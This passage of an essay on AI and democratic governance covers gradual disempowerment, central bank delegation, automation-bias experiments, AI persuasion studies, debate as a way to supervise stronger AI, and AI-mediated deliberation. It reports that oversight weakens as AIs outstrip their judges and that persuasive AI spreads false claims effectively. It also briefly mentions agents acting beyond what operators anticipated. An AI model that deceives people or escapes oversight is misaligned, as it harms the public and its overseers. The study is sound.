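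Kulveit has answered by asking whether companies and states would get AI representatives too. Suppose, for illustration, that people have 60 per cent of the influence in a society, and companies and states have 20 per cent each. If all three get AI representatives, people's share will not automatically rise, and it may fall because companies and states can afford more and better systems. Owning stock in AI companies might protect people's income, but it is hard to own a representative slice of an economy that technology is rapidly transforming. State payments would last only as long as the state wanted to make them or people could force it to.

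Another reply is that a well-behaved assistant might tell its user truthfully that people were losing power and that the government needed a major overhaul, but refuse to help with anything that might destabilise the government. It could still help her vote, organise and write to her representative. But many of the people who won political rights broke the law to do it, and assistants trained to obey the law might all refuse to help when people most needed them.

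Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom don't work, which seems to show that people can do well without being needed. But pensioners are a minority, and the workers who pay for them expect to grow old themselves. Kuwait is closer to what a population of pensioners might look like, since oil pays for its citizens' generous benefits and foreigners do much of the work. In 2024 the emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Kuwaitis remained well off, but they had less say over how long they would stay that way.

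*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why people couldn't deal with such problems as they appeared. Its author guesses that gradual disempowerment is ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. 80,000 Hours is also very uncertain how likely it is, but suggests that a late response might fail because, by the time the harm becomes obvious, officials may not understand the AI systems running essential services well enough to change them. A country that kept some people trained to run those services would have longer to respond than one that didn't.

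*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment on different grounds, because they assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. This is a large assumption, since AI depends on chip factories, power stations and investors, and a society in serious political trouble might be unable to sustain all three. That makes a steady loss of influence less likely, though a collapse might not leave people better off.

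Some critics accept the prediction but do not consider it a disaster. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), pointed out that Europe's aristocrats lost much of their influence in the Industrial Revolution, and that few people regret it. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, and remained citizens with the same rights as everyone else. The comparison is reassuring only to the extent that people would be guaranteed equally secure rights in a society run by AI.

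### Ministers and their officials

Governments have always depended on people who know more than the politicians in charge. In *Economy and Society*, published in 1922 after his death, Max Weber wrote that a politician facing a trained official is in the position of a "dilettante" facing an expert. He thought this was true whether the official served a king, a parliament or a people with the right to dismiss him. Much of the real authority belongs to the official who knows the files, even though the politician formally holds it.

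Weber's example is Frederick the Great, the king of Prussia, who issued repeated decrees to abolish serfdom. His officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. According to Weber, being an absolute monarch made Frederick weaker, because a ruler without a parliament or a free press has few ways of learning what his officials are doing.

Officials also protect their position by keeping what they know secret. Weber thought that a bureaucracy naturally prefers a poorly informed parliament, and he argued in 1918 that Germany's parliament needed the power to hold inquiries. Its committees could then demand documents and cross-examine officials in front of other experts. The members would still know less than the officials, but they would only need to know enough to notice when an official was avoiding a question or when two experts could not both be right.

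He thought private business was the only group that knew more than officials, at least about its own affairs. A ministry that misunderstood the steel industry would soon hear from steelmakers. Steelmakers have their own interests, but their complaints give a minister another account to compare with her officials'.

Weber also noticed that a bureaucracy will work for almost anyone who gains control of it. An army that occupies a country can usually replace a few people at the top and keep the rest of the administration running. An AI system that obeyed whoever had the right password would be even more convenient for an occupier. But officials sometimes resign, leak documents or refuse orders. Alexander's AI soldiers are an attempt to build similar resistance into a machine.

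### Why governments gave up control of interest rates

Central banks are a more deliberate case of experts governing. In most rich countries, unelected officials set interest rates, which affect what people pay for their mortgages and whether they keep their jobs. Politicians gave them this power mainly because voters no longer believed politicians' promises.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem in 1977, and a simple model shows how it works. Suppose that a government gains b for each percentage point by which inflation exceeds what people expected, because surprise inflation briefly creates jobs. Inflation itself does harm equal to half its square. If inflation is π and people expect πᵉ, the government's payoff is

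b(π − πᵉ) − π²/2.

Once people have formed their expectations, the government does best by setting inflation at π = b. But people can work this out and will expect b, so inflation doesn't surprise them and creates no extra jobs. The government's payoff is then −b²/2. If b is 4, the country gets inflation of 4 per cent and nothing in return. If the government could credibly promise zero inflation, its payoff would rise to zero. A central bank that cares only about inflation can make that promise credible.

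The central bank in this model knows no more than the government and is useful because it has slightly different goals. The case for giving decisions to AI usually rests on what the AI knows, so the success of central banks supports that case less than it might seem to. Their success would better support using AI to keep a promise that politicians keep breaking, such as a limit on emissions.

### Who sets the goal

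Countries have delegated different amounts of this power. In Britain, the elected government sets the inflation target, currently 2 per cent, and since 1997 the Bank of England has chosen the interest rates to meet it. A committee of nine decides by majority vote, and the Treasury chooses four of its members from outside the Bank. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must write the Chancellor an open letter explaining why. In extreme circumstances the Treasury can temporarily take back control of interest rates, and Parliament can change the whole arrangement by law.

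British politicians set the goal, check the result and can reverse the delegation, while the Bank of England chooses the means. In America, Congress tells the Federal Reserve to pursue stable prices and high employment, but the Fed decided in 2012 that stable prices meant inflation of 2 per cent. The European Central Bank also chose its own inflation target. Its basic mandate comes from a treaty that every member state would have to agree to change, so voters would find it much harder to take the power back.

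### Tucker's conditions

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked when a democracy may rightly delegate power like this. In *Unelected Power* (2018) he sets conditions for handing a policy to an agency that politicians cannot direct from day to day. Put simply, the main ones are:

1. The legislature can state the goal clearly.
2. The public's preferences about it are fairly stable, and failure would be very costly.
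3. Politicians would struggle to stick to the policy if they kept control of it.
4. The agency's tools can be expected to work, and there are experts outside the agency who can judge how it uses them.
5. The agency does not have to make big choices about who gets what, about society's values, or about who holds political power.
6. The legislature is able to oversee the agency and to judge whether the whole arrangement is working.

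Under these conditions, legitimacy depends on the kind of decision as well as the competence of whoever makes it. An AI that kept a power grid at the right voltage would meet most of them. An AI that decided whether to flood an inhabited valley would fail the fifth, however good its judgement was, because it would be choosing whose losses count for more. The third condition would exclude many tasks that people now want to give to AI. If politicians could do a task well with an AI's advice, Tucker's reasoning gives them no grounds to make the AI independent.

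Even central banks do not always meet his conditions. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Bank of England created money to buy hundreds of billions of pounds of bonds, which raised the price of shares and other assets. In 2012 the Bank reported that the richest 5 per cent of households held about 40 per cent of households' financial assets outside pensions. The purchases may have saved many jobs, so poorer people were not necessarily worse off. But officials with a narrow goal were making decisions that had large effects on how economic gains were shared, and nobody had changed the law to give them that role.

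### What happened to inflation

The best-known evidence that central bank independence works is Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers's *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), which compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged inflation of about 3 per cent, while Italy, Spain and New Zealand averaged above 7 per cent. Growth and unemployment were no worse in the countries with independent central banks, so independence appeared to do no harm to the economy.

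This pattern comes from only 16 countries and could easily reflect something else about them. Adam Posen argued in 1993 that countries with powerful financial industries tend to have both low inflation and independent central banks, because banks dislike inflation and lobby against it. If so, legal independence alone would do little to lower inflation. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti studied 72 countries in 1992 and found that legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, how often the governor was replaced predicted inflation better.

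Turkey shows how this can go wrong. Its president wanted lower interest rates and dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. Official inflation passed 85 per cent in October 2022. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine contributed, but euro area inflation peaked below 11 per cent in the same month.

Independent central banks made a serious mistake of their own in 2021, when many of them expected high inflation to pass quickly. In Britain, inflation reached 11.1 per cent the next year. Economists outside the banks had warned of this, newspapers printed their warnings, and members of parliament questioned the governor of the Bank of England about them. The banks raised interest rates, and by autumn 2024 inflation was within half a point of 2 per cent in Britain, America and the euro area, partly because energy prices had fallen. Anyone could see that the experts had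 missed their target, even people who did not know how to set an interest rate.

### Which of these controls would work on AI

Politicians could control central bankers partly because they had other experts to consult. AI systems from different companies could check each other's advice in the same way, and might do it more cheaply and thoroughly than any committee of economists. The systems would have to be different enough not to make the same mistakes. They would also have to remain rivals, though Ball notes that in the Hugging Face incident, AI agents built on each other's discoveries in ways their operators had not anticipated. And people would need to be able to follow the disagreement. A member of parliament who can learn a lot from two economists arguing about inflation might learn nothing from two superintelligences arguing about something she cannot understand.

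An AI would be easier to dismiss than an official in some ways. A ministry can switch to another company's AI much faster than it can train a new generation of officials, and it doesn't have to deal with pensions or a trade union. But dismissal only works if something else can do the job. If every capable replacement is another AI, the ministry can replace a bad system but will still depend on AI. If all its systems come from one company, it may not be able to replace a bad one at all. Turkey's experience also suggests that a leader who can replace an AI whenever he dislikes its advice may end up with one that tells him what he wants to hear.

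Central banking also changes slowly. The Bank of England's committee normally meets eight times a year, and a change in interest rates can take two years to have its full effect. Members of parliament who learned how the Bank worked in 2005 could still follow most of what it was doing in 2015. The length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles within months, so by the time a committee has learned to question one system, the ministry may be using a much more capable one. Legislators could slow the adoption of new systems by requiring a long trial before one took over a public task. Government agencies would then be using older systems than their competitors, which would be easier for a tax office to accept than for an army.

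A narrow goal is the control that would carry over best to AI. A government could give even a highly capable AI one task and a clear measure of success, and have an independent statistical office do the measuring. Keeping the goal narrow would be difficult because, as Rost described, a successful system's mandate tends to grow. Legislators can refuse each extension, but the drawbacks of refusing would be visible, while the benefit of keeping control would be hard to see.

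Central bankers are restrained by their ties to other people, a safeguard that nobody had to design and that AI most clearly lacks. They are paid in the currency they manage, and their neighbours have mortgages. They also want public esteem, which Tucker relies on to keep them faithful to their task. They need hundreds of people to carry out their decisions, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist. An AI could run the same policy without a salary, a reputation or any staff. Alignment research would have to design in the concern for other people that central bankers normally acquire by living among them.

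## Controlled experiments: people deciding with AI advice

Members of parliament can oversee a central bank without knowing how to set interest rates, as long as they notice when its experts make a mistake. Experiments can test whether people notice when an AI adviser makes a mistake. Researchers give people a task and advice from an AI, then compare their decisions with those of people who got better advice or none.

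### Catching wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's advice even when they have information that should lead them to reject it. It can make them act on bad advice, or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Experiments with chatbots mostly measure how often people act on bad advice, because researchers can easily plant a wrong answer.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles whose nonprofit organisations help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 had no AI help, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy from 53 to 100 per cent.

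On the questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, the control group got 38 per cent right, and a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. The drop was largest on easy questions, where accuracy fell by about two-thirds, so many caseworkers must have given up answers they would have reached by themselves. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04, and they agreed with a bad chatbot about as often as with a good one.

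Training people to evaluate AI critically does not make them immune to its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Half could consult sound recommendations from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The other half could consult recommendations that included errors the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases, and they scored 14 points lower on diagnostic reasoning. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the 14-point gap may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than harm from bad advice.

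Public officials may be more careful. In one experiment, 1,345 Dutch civil servants were no more likely to follow a prediction about a teacher's performance when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. They took part shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, which may have made them more cautious. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each person identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. Their training may be the reason, but people who choose a military academy also differ from the public in other ways.

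Some of the older evidence probably exaggerates the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it reviewed and no sign of it in four. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the decisions. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks from their own jobs. In an experiment with 2,784 people, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants also corrected fewer of an AI's errors when doing so took extra work.

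Unfair advice may be harder to catch than false advice. EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission team, reported an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were just as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Each recommendation to reject an applicant can look reasonable by itself. The discrimination appears only across many decisions, and a single overseer may never see enough of them to notice it.

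People do better when they are shown which pieces of AI advice to check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, describes a trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, whose advice contained planted errors in half of the cases. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green rating of each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. But the ratings came from three other AI models, which might share some of ChatGPT's mistakes.

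### What a person adds to a stronger AI

Someone who catches most of an AI's errors can still make the final decisions worse. Suppose an AI is right in 990 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer objects to nine of its ten errors but also to one in twenty of its correct answers. If she replaces every answer she objects to, she will correct at most nine and spoil about 50. She would be more useful if her objections led only to a second look, which would then be needed for about 59 cases instead of 1,000.

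*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people, AI, and the two together across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Adding a person helped when the person was better at the task than the AI, and hurt when the AI was better. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making decisions, and results were better in those that involved creating something. Most of the AI in these experiments was much weaker than today's.

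The pattern continued with chatbots. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to diagnose up to six cases. Half had access to GPT-4, a 2023 model. They scored 76 per cent and the others 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* points out that GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the physicians who worked without it.

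How people use the AI probably matters. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians work with an AI system that compared its diagnosis with theirs and discussed the differences. The clinicians did better than colleagues with ordinary resources, but no better than the AI alone.

The Los Angeles caseworkers had the same difficulty with good advice. When the chatbot was at least 96 per cent accurate, they got 76 per cent of the questions right, compared with 49 per cent for the control group, but they would have scored much higher by copying the chatbot. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still chose a wrong answer about a third of the time. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "underreliance plateau". The caseworkers trusted the chatbot too much when it was wrong and too little when it was right because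 they could not tell good suggestions from bad ones.

Laws that require a person to oversee an AI usually assume that she will improve its decisions. These experiments give little support for that assumption when the AI is clearly better at the task, and an employer who cared only about accuracy would then have a reason to remove her. Keeping her would need another justification, such as her right to refuse or the need for someone to answer for the result.

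### Persuasion

An adviser can also change what people want to do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders ranged from GPT-4o to 2026 models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

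The strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. Forty-three of them then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still lost by 4.1 points.

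AI seems to have won by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The more factual claims a persuader made, the further opinion moved, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt that the persuader had made things up.

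In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Before deciding, some talked to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, and others talked to Claude Opus 4.6. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

It is less clear whether the AI changed people's goals or only their beliefs. Someone who comes to support a policy after reading dozens of claims about it may want the same things as before but now expect the policy to deliver them. Likewise, the AI was instructed to give donors facts about what their money would achieve, so some donors may always have wanted to help children and only learned that a small gift could. To separate the two, an experiment would have to hold people's factual beliefs fixed and test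 whether their choices still changed. But a change in beliefs can be enough to change a vote, and whoever instructs the AI chooses which way it tries to persuade people.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months after the conversation. One conversation therefore has little lasting influence. But hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and the experiments did not measure the effect of years of such conversations.

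### Judging a debate between two AI systems

If one AI leads people to a false belief, a second AI might be able to correct it. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that people could supervise very capable AI through debate, in which two equally capable systems argue for different answers and a person or a weaker AI judges. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one, so a judge who could never have found the answer might still recognise it. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which the judge can question a single AI that argues for one, possibly wrong, answer.

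Early results depended heavily on whether the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, AI systems debated questions about a story that only they could read, and human judges answered 88 per cent correctly, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. When the debaters have no such private information, debate has not consistently helped judges do better than they would alone. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate improved human judges' accuracy on disputed claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 per cent, while consultancy slightly reduced it.

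In the newest study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people across five experiments to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft. About half started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. The participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single AI consultant, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is no real change.

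Debate clearly made people's judgements more accurate, but not by much. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which is too small to be confident that 57.6 per cent is better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related questions that nobody had debated, but the improvement there, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, was not statistically significant. A weighted vote among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

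Debate gave mixed results with AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. These results matter because people are too slow and expensive to judge millions of debates, so companies would like weaker AI systems to do most of the judging.

Debate may also work less well as the gap in ability between the debaters and the judge grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four contests between an AI and its overseer, in which researchers scored both sides' ability with ratings like those used in chess. Debate was the most successful of the four for a given gap in ability, but all four became less successful as the supervised AI became stronger.

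The rules of a debate could affect its outcome. Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words, and similar limits on length and speed removed AI's advantage over the champion debaters. A committee hearing rival AI systems might benefit from such limits, so that neither side could win by making more claims than anyone could check.

### Losing the skill to check

Checking an AI is easier for people who can do the work themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation removes the practice its supervisors need. Engineers automate the routine work and leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, and machines tend to fail in unusual situations, which require more skill than routine ones. Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant may cope well because they used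 to run it by hand, but that their successors will not have that experience.

The best-known evidence that AI has this effect comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths called adenomas that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4 per cent of those from the three months after.

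This study was observational. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so the decline could have come from a change in the patients, the season or something else at the centres.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures in the first phase and 27.2 per cent in the last. The inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, and was 36.3 per cent after it was removed. That final rate was not significantly different from their starting rate once the researchers accounted for differences between patients.

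The Norwegian trial was not randomised either, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The result for experienced doctors is more informative, because it makes a loss as large as the one in the Polish study unlikely. But AI had not improved their results, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose skill. The two studies leave open whether experienced doctors lose skill after using AI for a few months.

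People who are still learning may be more vulnerable. In a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues let some of them practise mathematics with GPT-4. Those students solved more practice problems, but did 17 per cent worse in a later exam without AI than students who had practised without it. Students whose version of GPT-4 gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. The results support Bainbridge's worry about the second generation of supervisors. A ministry that wanted people who could still plan a power grid would have to give its trainees real planning work, and accept that they would sometimes do it worse than the AI.

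### Answer keys and short tasks

Most of these experiments depend on researchers knowing the right answer, which lets them plant an error in a diagnosis or a benefits rule, or score a debate. They could not do this with a choice about ends, such as whether to flood the valley. The persuasion experiments did deal with contested policies, so researchers could measure whether people changed their minds but not whether they should have.

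The tasks were also short. The caseworkers spent less than 40 seconds on a typical question, the West Point survey took about 12 minutes, and the physicians had about an hour. A national energy plan takes years, which gives ministers time to get second opinions and see early results, and gives journalists and opposition parties time to look for mistakes. An institution might therefore catch errors that its individual members would miss. But over those years staff could also lose the habit of checking, and an adviser would have many chances to influence which options anyone considers.

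Planted errors were also unusually common. The physicians in Pakistan who received flawed advice got it in half their cases, while a minister with an excellent AI might see one serious mistake in several years. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If that holds for government, people would be even less likely to catch a very good adviser's rare mistakes than these experiments suggest.

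## Field trials: AI in public deliberation

Most people in those experiments had a correct answer to find. AI might still help a country's people find out what they can agree on when a question has no correct answer, such as whether to lower the voting age.

Deliberation, or structured discussion in which people exchange reasons before a collective decision, is hard to do on a large scale. An election gives millions of people an equal vote without requiring them to think about the issues. In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen residents study a question and think about it carefully, but there are often no more than 200 members. Consulting everyone affected can take decades. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the American patients, experts and campaigners who helped rewrite the rules for allocating donated kidneys.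 Doctors and patient groups praised the new rules, but the process took 20 years.

AI could speed up public deliberation by summarising what people say, proposing a position for them to accept or reject, or voting on their behalf. People keep much more control over a system that summarises than over one that votes for them.

### Polis and the taxi rules in Taiwan

Polis, a consultation website, asks people to write short statements about an issue and vote on each other's. Its software groups people who vote alike and looks for statements with support in every group. It can do this without a language model because people write all the statements.

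In 2015 vTaiwan, a project run by civic-minded Taiwanese programmers with government support, used Polis to consult the public about Uber, whose drivers were carrying passengers without taxi licences. Supporters and opponents of Uber formed separate groups at first, but they turned out to agree on several points, including insurance and better taxi service. These points shaped a public meeting between officials, Uber, taxi companies and academics. In October 2016 the transport ministry introduced a new category of taxi that customers could hail by app and that did not have to be yellow. Its drivers still needed a professional licence. Uber suspended its service for about two months in early 2017, after the government raised the fines for unlicensed driving.

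The ministry might have written similar rules anyway, so it is hard to say how much the consultation mattered. The public wrote the statements and software showed where people agreed, but officials answerable to an elected government decided on the rules, which a later government could change. The government could also have ignored the result. That protects the public from a flawed consultation, but it also lets ministers take only the parts of the advice they like.

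### Summarising thousands of opinions

Someone still has to turn those statements and votes into a report. Revel and Pénigaud quote Polis's founder, Colin Megill, as saying that the conversations take a lot of work to moderate and the results are often dense. A language model can write a readable report almost instantly, but it may leave out some people's views.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well AI models summarise people's opinions. For each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy, 300 Americans answered in their own words, and five models summarised the answers. Another 4,500 people each wrote their opinion and then rated how well a summary represented it. The researchers trained an automatic judge on these ratings and used it to compare 18 models. The models tended to under-represent minority views.

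People's ability to check the AI's work is therefore the first part of steering to weaken. Nobody can read 10,000 comments to check whether a one-page summary is fair, and another AI is not yet a reliable substitute. The automatic judge's scores correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.48), and those from general-purpose AI models matched people's less closely.

Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing the work so that people can follow it, though the idea still needs testing. A town could split 1,000 residents into 100 online tables of ten. The AI would write a statement for each table, combine these statements ten at a time, and then combine the ten results into one. Each resident could check her own table's statement and see what happened to it at the next stage.

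### The Habermas Machine

An AI that proposes a position writes something that perhaps nobody has said and asks people to adopt it. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He thought that rational people would come to agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. It works as follows:

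1. About five people each write a short opinion in private, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model uses these opinions to write many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the statements.
4. The system uses the predicted rankings to hold a simulated election, and shows people the statements that do best.
5. The participants rank these statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
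6. The system repeats the process with the criticisms, and participants rank the revised statements.
7. Participants choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

Each question takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never talk to each other. They preferred the revised statement about two-thirds of the time. In a further experiment, people ranked revised statements higher when the machine had received their criticisms than when it had not, so the criticisms seem to have improved the statements.

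The researchers compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for statements that their group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time, a modest win over amateurs. Professional mediators might have done better. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

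Groups also became less divided. The gap between the majority's and the minority's share of a group grew by about eight percentage points on average after deliberation, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. People who only read and rated one another's opinions moved no closer together. But groups converged by a similar amount when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so mediation may matter more than whether a machine does it.

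The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29 per cent of a divided group on average, and by the researchers' measure their opinions carried 29 per cent of the weight in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. It probably helped that the groups were tiny and that their members, unlike the people whose opinions the 18 models summarised, could object. Even so, participants' own views shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

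The researchers also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. After three weekly one-hour sessions, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country had risen from 39 to 51 per cent, while opinions on Brexit had not changed. The assembly heard no experts. No government decision depended on it, so its members had little reason to exaggerate their views or campaign.

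### Doubts about using it in politics

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away from a real consultation, the other participants may find it easier to agree, but their statement will represent fewer people.

Participants would also have more reason to cheat. The Habermas Machine relies on people writing what they really think, and Tessler and colleagues accept that some might learn to get a better result by misstating their opinions. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studies how hostile participants can skew an AI-written consensus.

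Another worry is that a statement everyone can endorse may be too vague to act on. Agreeing that energy should be "affordable and fair", for example, does not help a government decide whether to flood a valley for a hydroelectric dam. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of producing a consensus statement on an experimental website. Two AI judges rated the website's own method best at representing participants, but gave its statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how readily a policymaker could act on them.

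Agreement on a written statement may also be fragile if the people involved have never met. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics behind the Habermas Machine but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. People who trust each other may be more willing to keep to an agreement once it requires them to give something up.

### Whether losers accept the result

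Mediation cannot resolve every disagreement, so some decisions will have a losing side. Political scientists call that side's willingness to accept the decision as legitimate "losers' consent." *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could strengthen it.

The study had 181 participants, all American online workers, in four groups of 42 to 48 people. One group took a 45-minute voice interview with an AI about their lives and their views on work. Another saw an interactive display of what other people had told the interviewer. The third group did both, and the fourth did neither.

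Everyone voted on three proposals: to raise the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, to use race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and to strongly favour domestic job applicants. The display showed each interviewed person as a small figure, positioned by how strongly an AI predicted they would support the proposal. Participants had to open three profiles, from people with low, medium and high predicted support, and could hear those people describe their experiences in their own voices. They listened to about six minutes of audio on average. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them.

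The table shows the display's effect on people who had not taken the interview. Effects are in standard deviations, which measure how much answers vary from person to person. A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the display made no difference.

| What changed | Effect of the display | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the decision | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
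| Trust in the decision | 0.71 | below 0.001 |
| Willingness to abide by it | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Sense that their input mattered | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Support for the policy | 0.10 | 0.32 |

People on the losing side trusted the result more but did not come to like the policy. They also said they were more willing to abide by the decision, but the evidence for this is weaker, and nobody had to abide by it. The comparison group saw only the result, so a simple explanation written by a person might also have helped.

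The display raised trust by only about 0.18 among people who had taken the interview, 0.53 less than among those who had not. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewees felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse to losing. The people who had not taken the interview were new recruits, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways. But if the explanation is right, the method works least well for the people who are most invested, and someone who had spent years fighting a dam would be far more invested than someone who had talked to an AI for 45 minutes.

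The decisions were also fake. The researchers arranged for everyone to lose and chose which profiles to display so that the crowd seemed to favour the other side. Some participants suspected the percentages were not real, but one was reassured after finding their own recording among the profiles. Giving everyone a similar experience of losing made the groups comparable, but it also means the display increased trust in results that no vote had produced. A government could use a similar display to win acceptance for a decision it had already made. People's trust in a process is therefore poor evidence that it was legitimate, unless somebody independent can check the votes.

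Participants seemed to understand this. Several wanted to see how people had voted and why a proposal had failed, and some wanted a way to revise it. One said they would respect a decision they disliked, but could still protest and write letters.

### When a draft becomes an instruction

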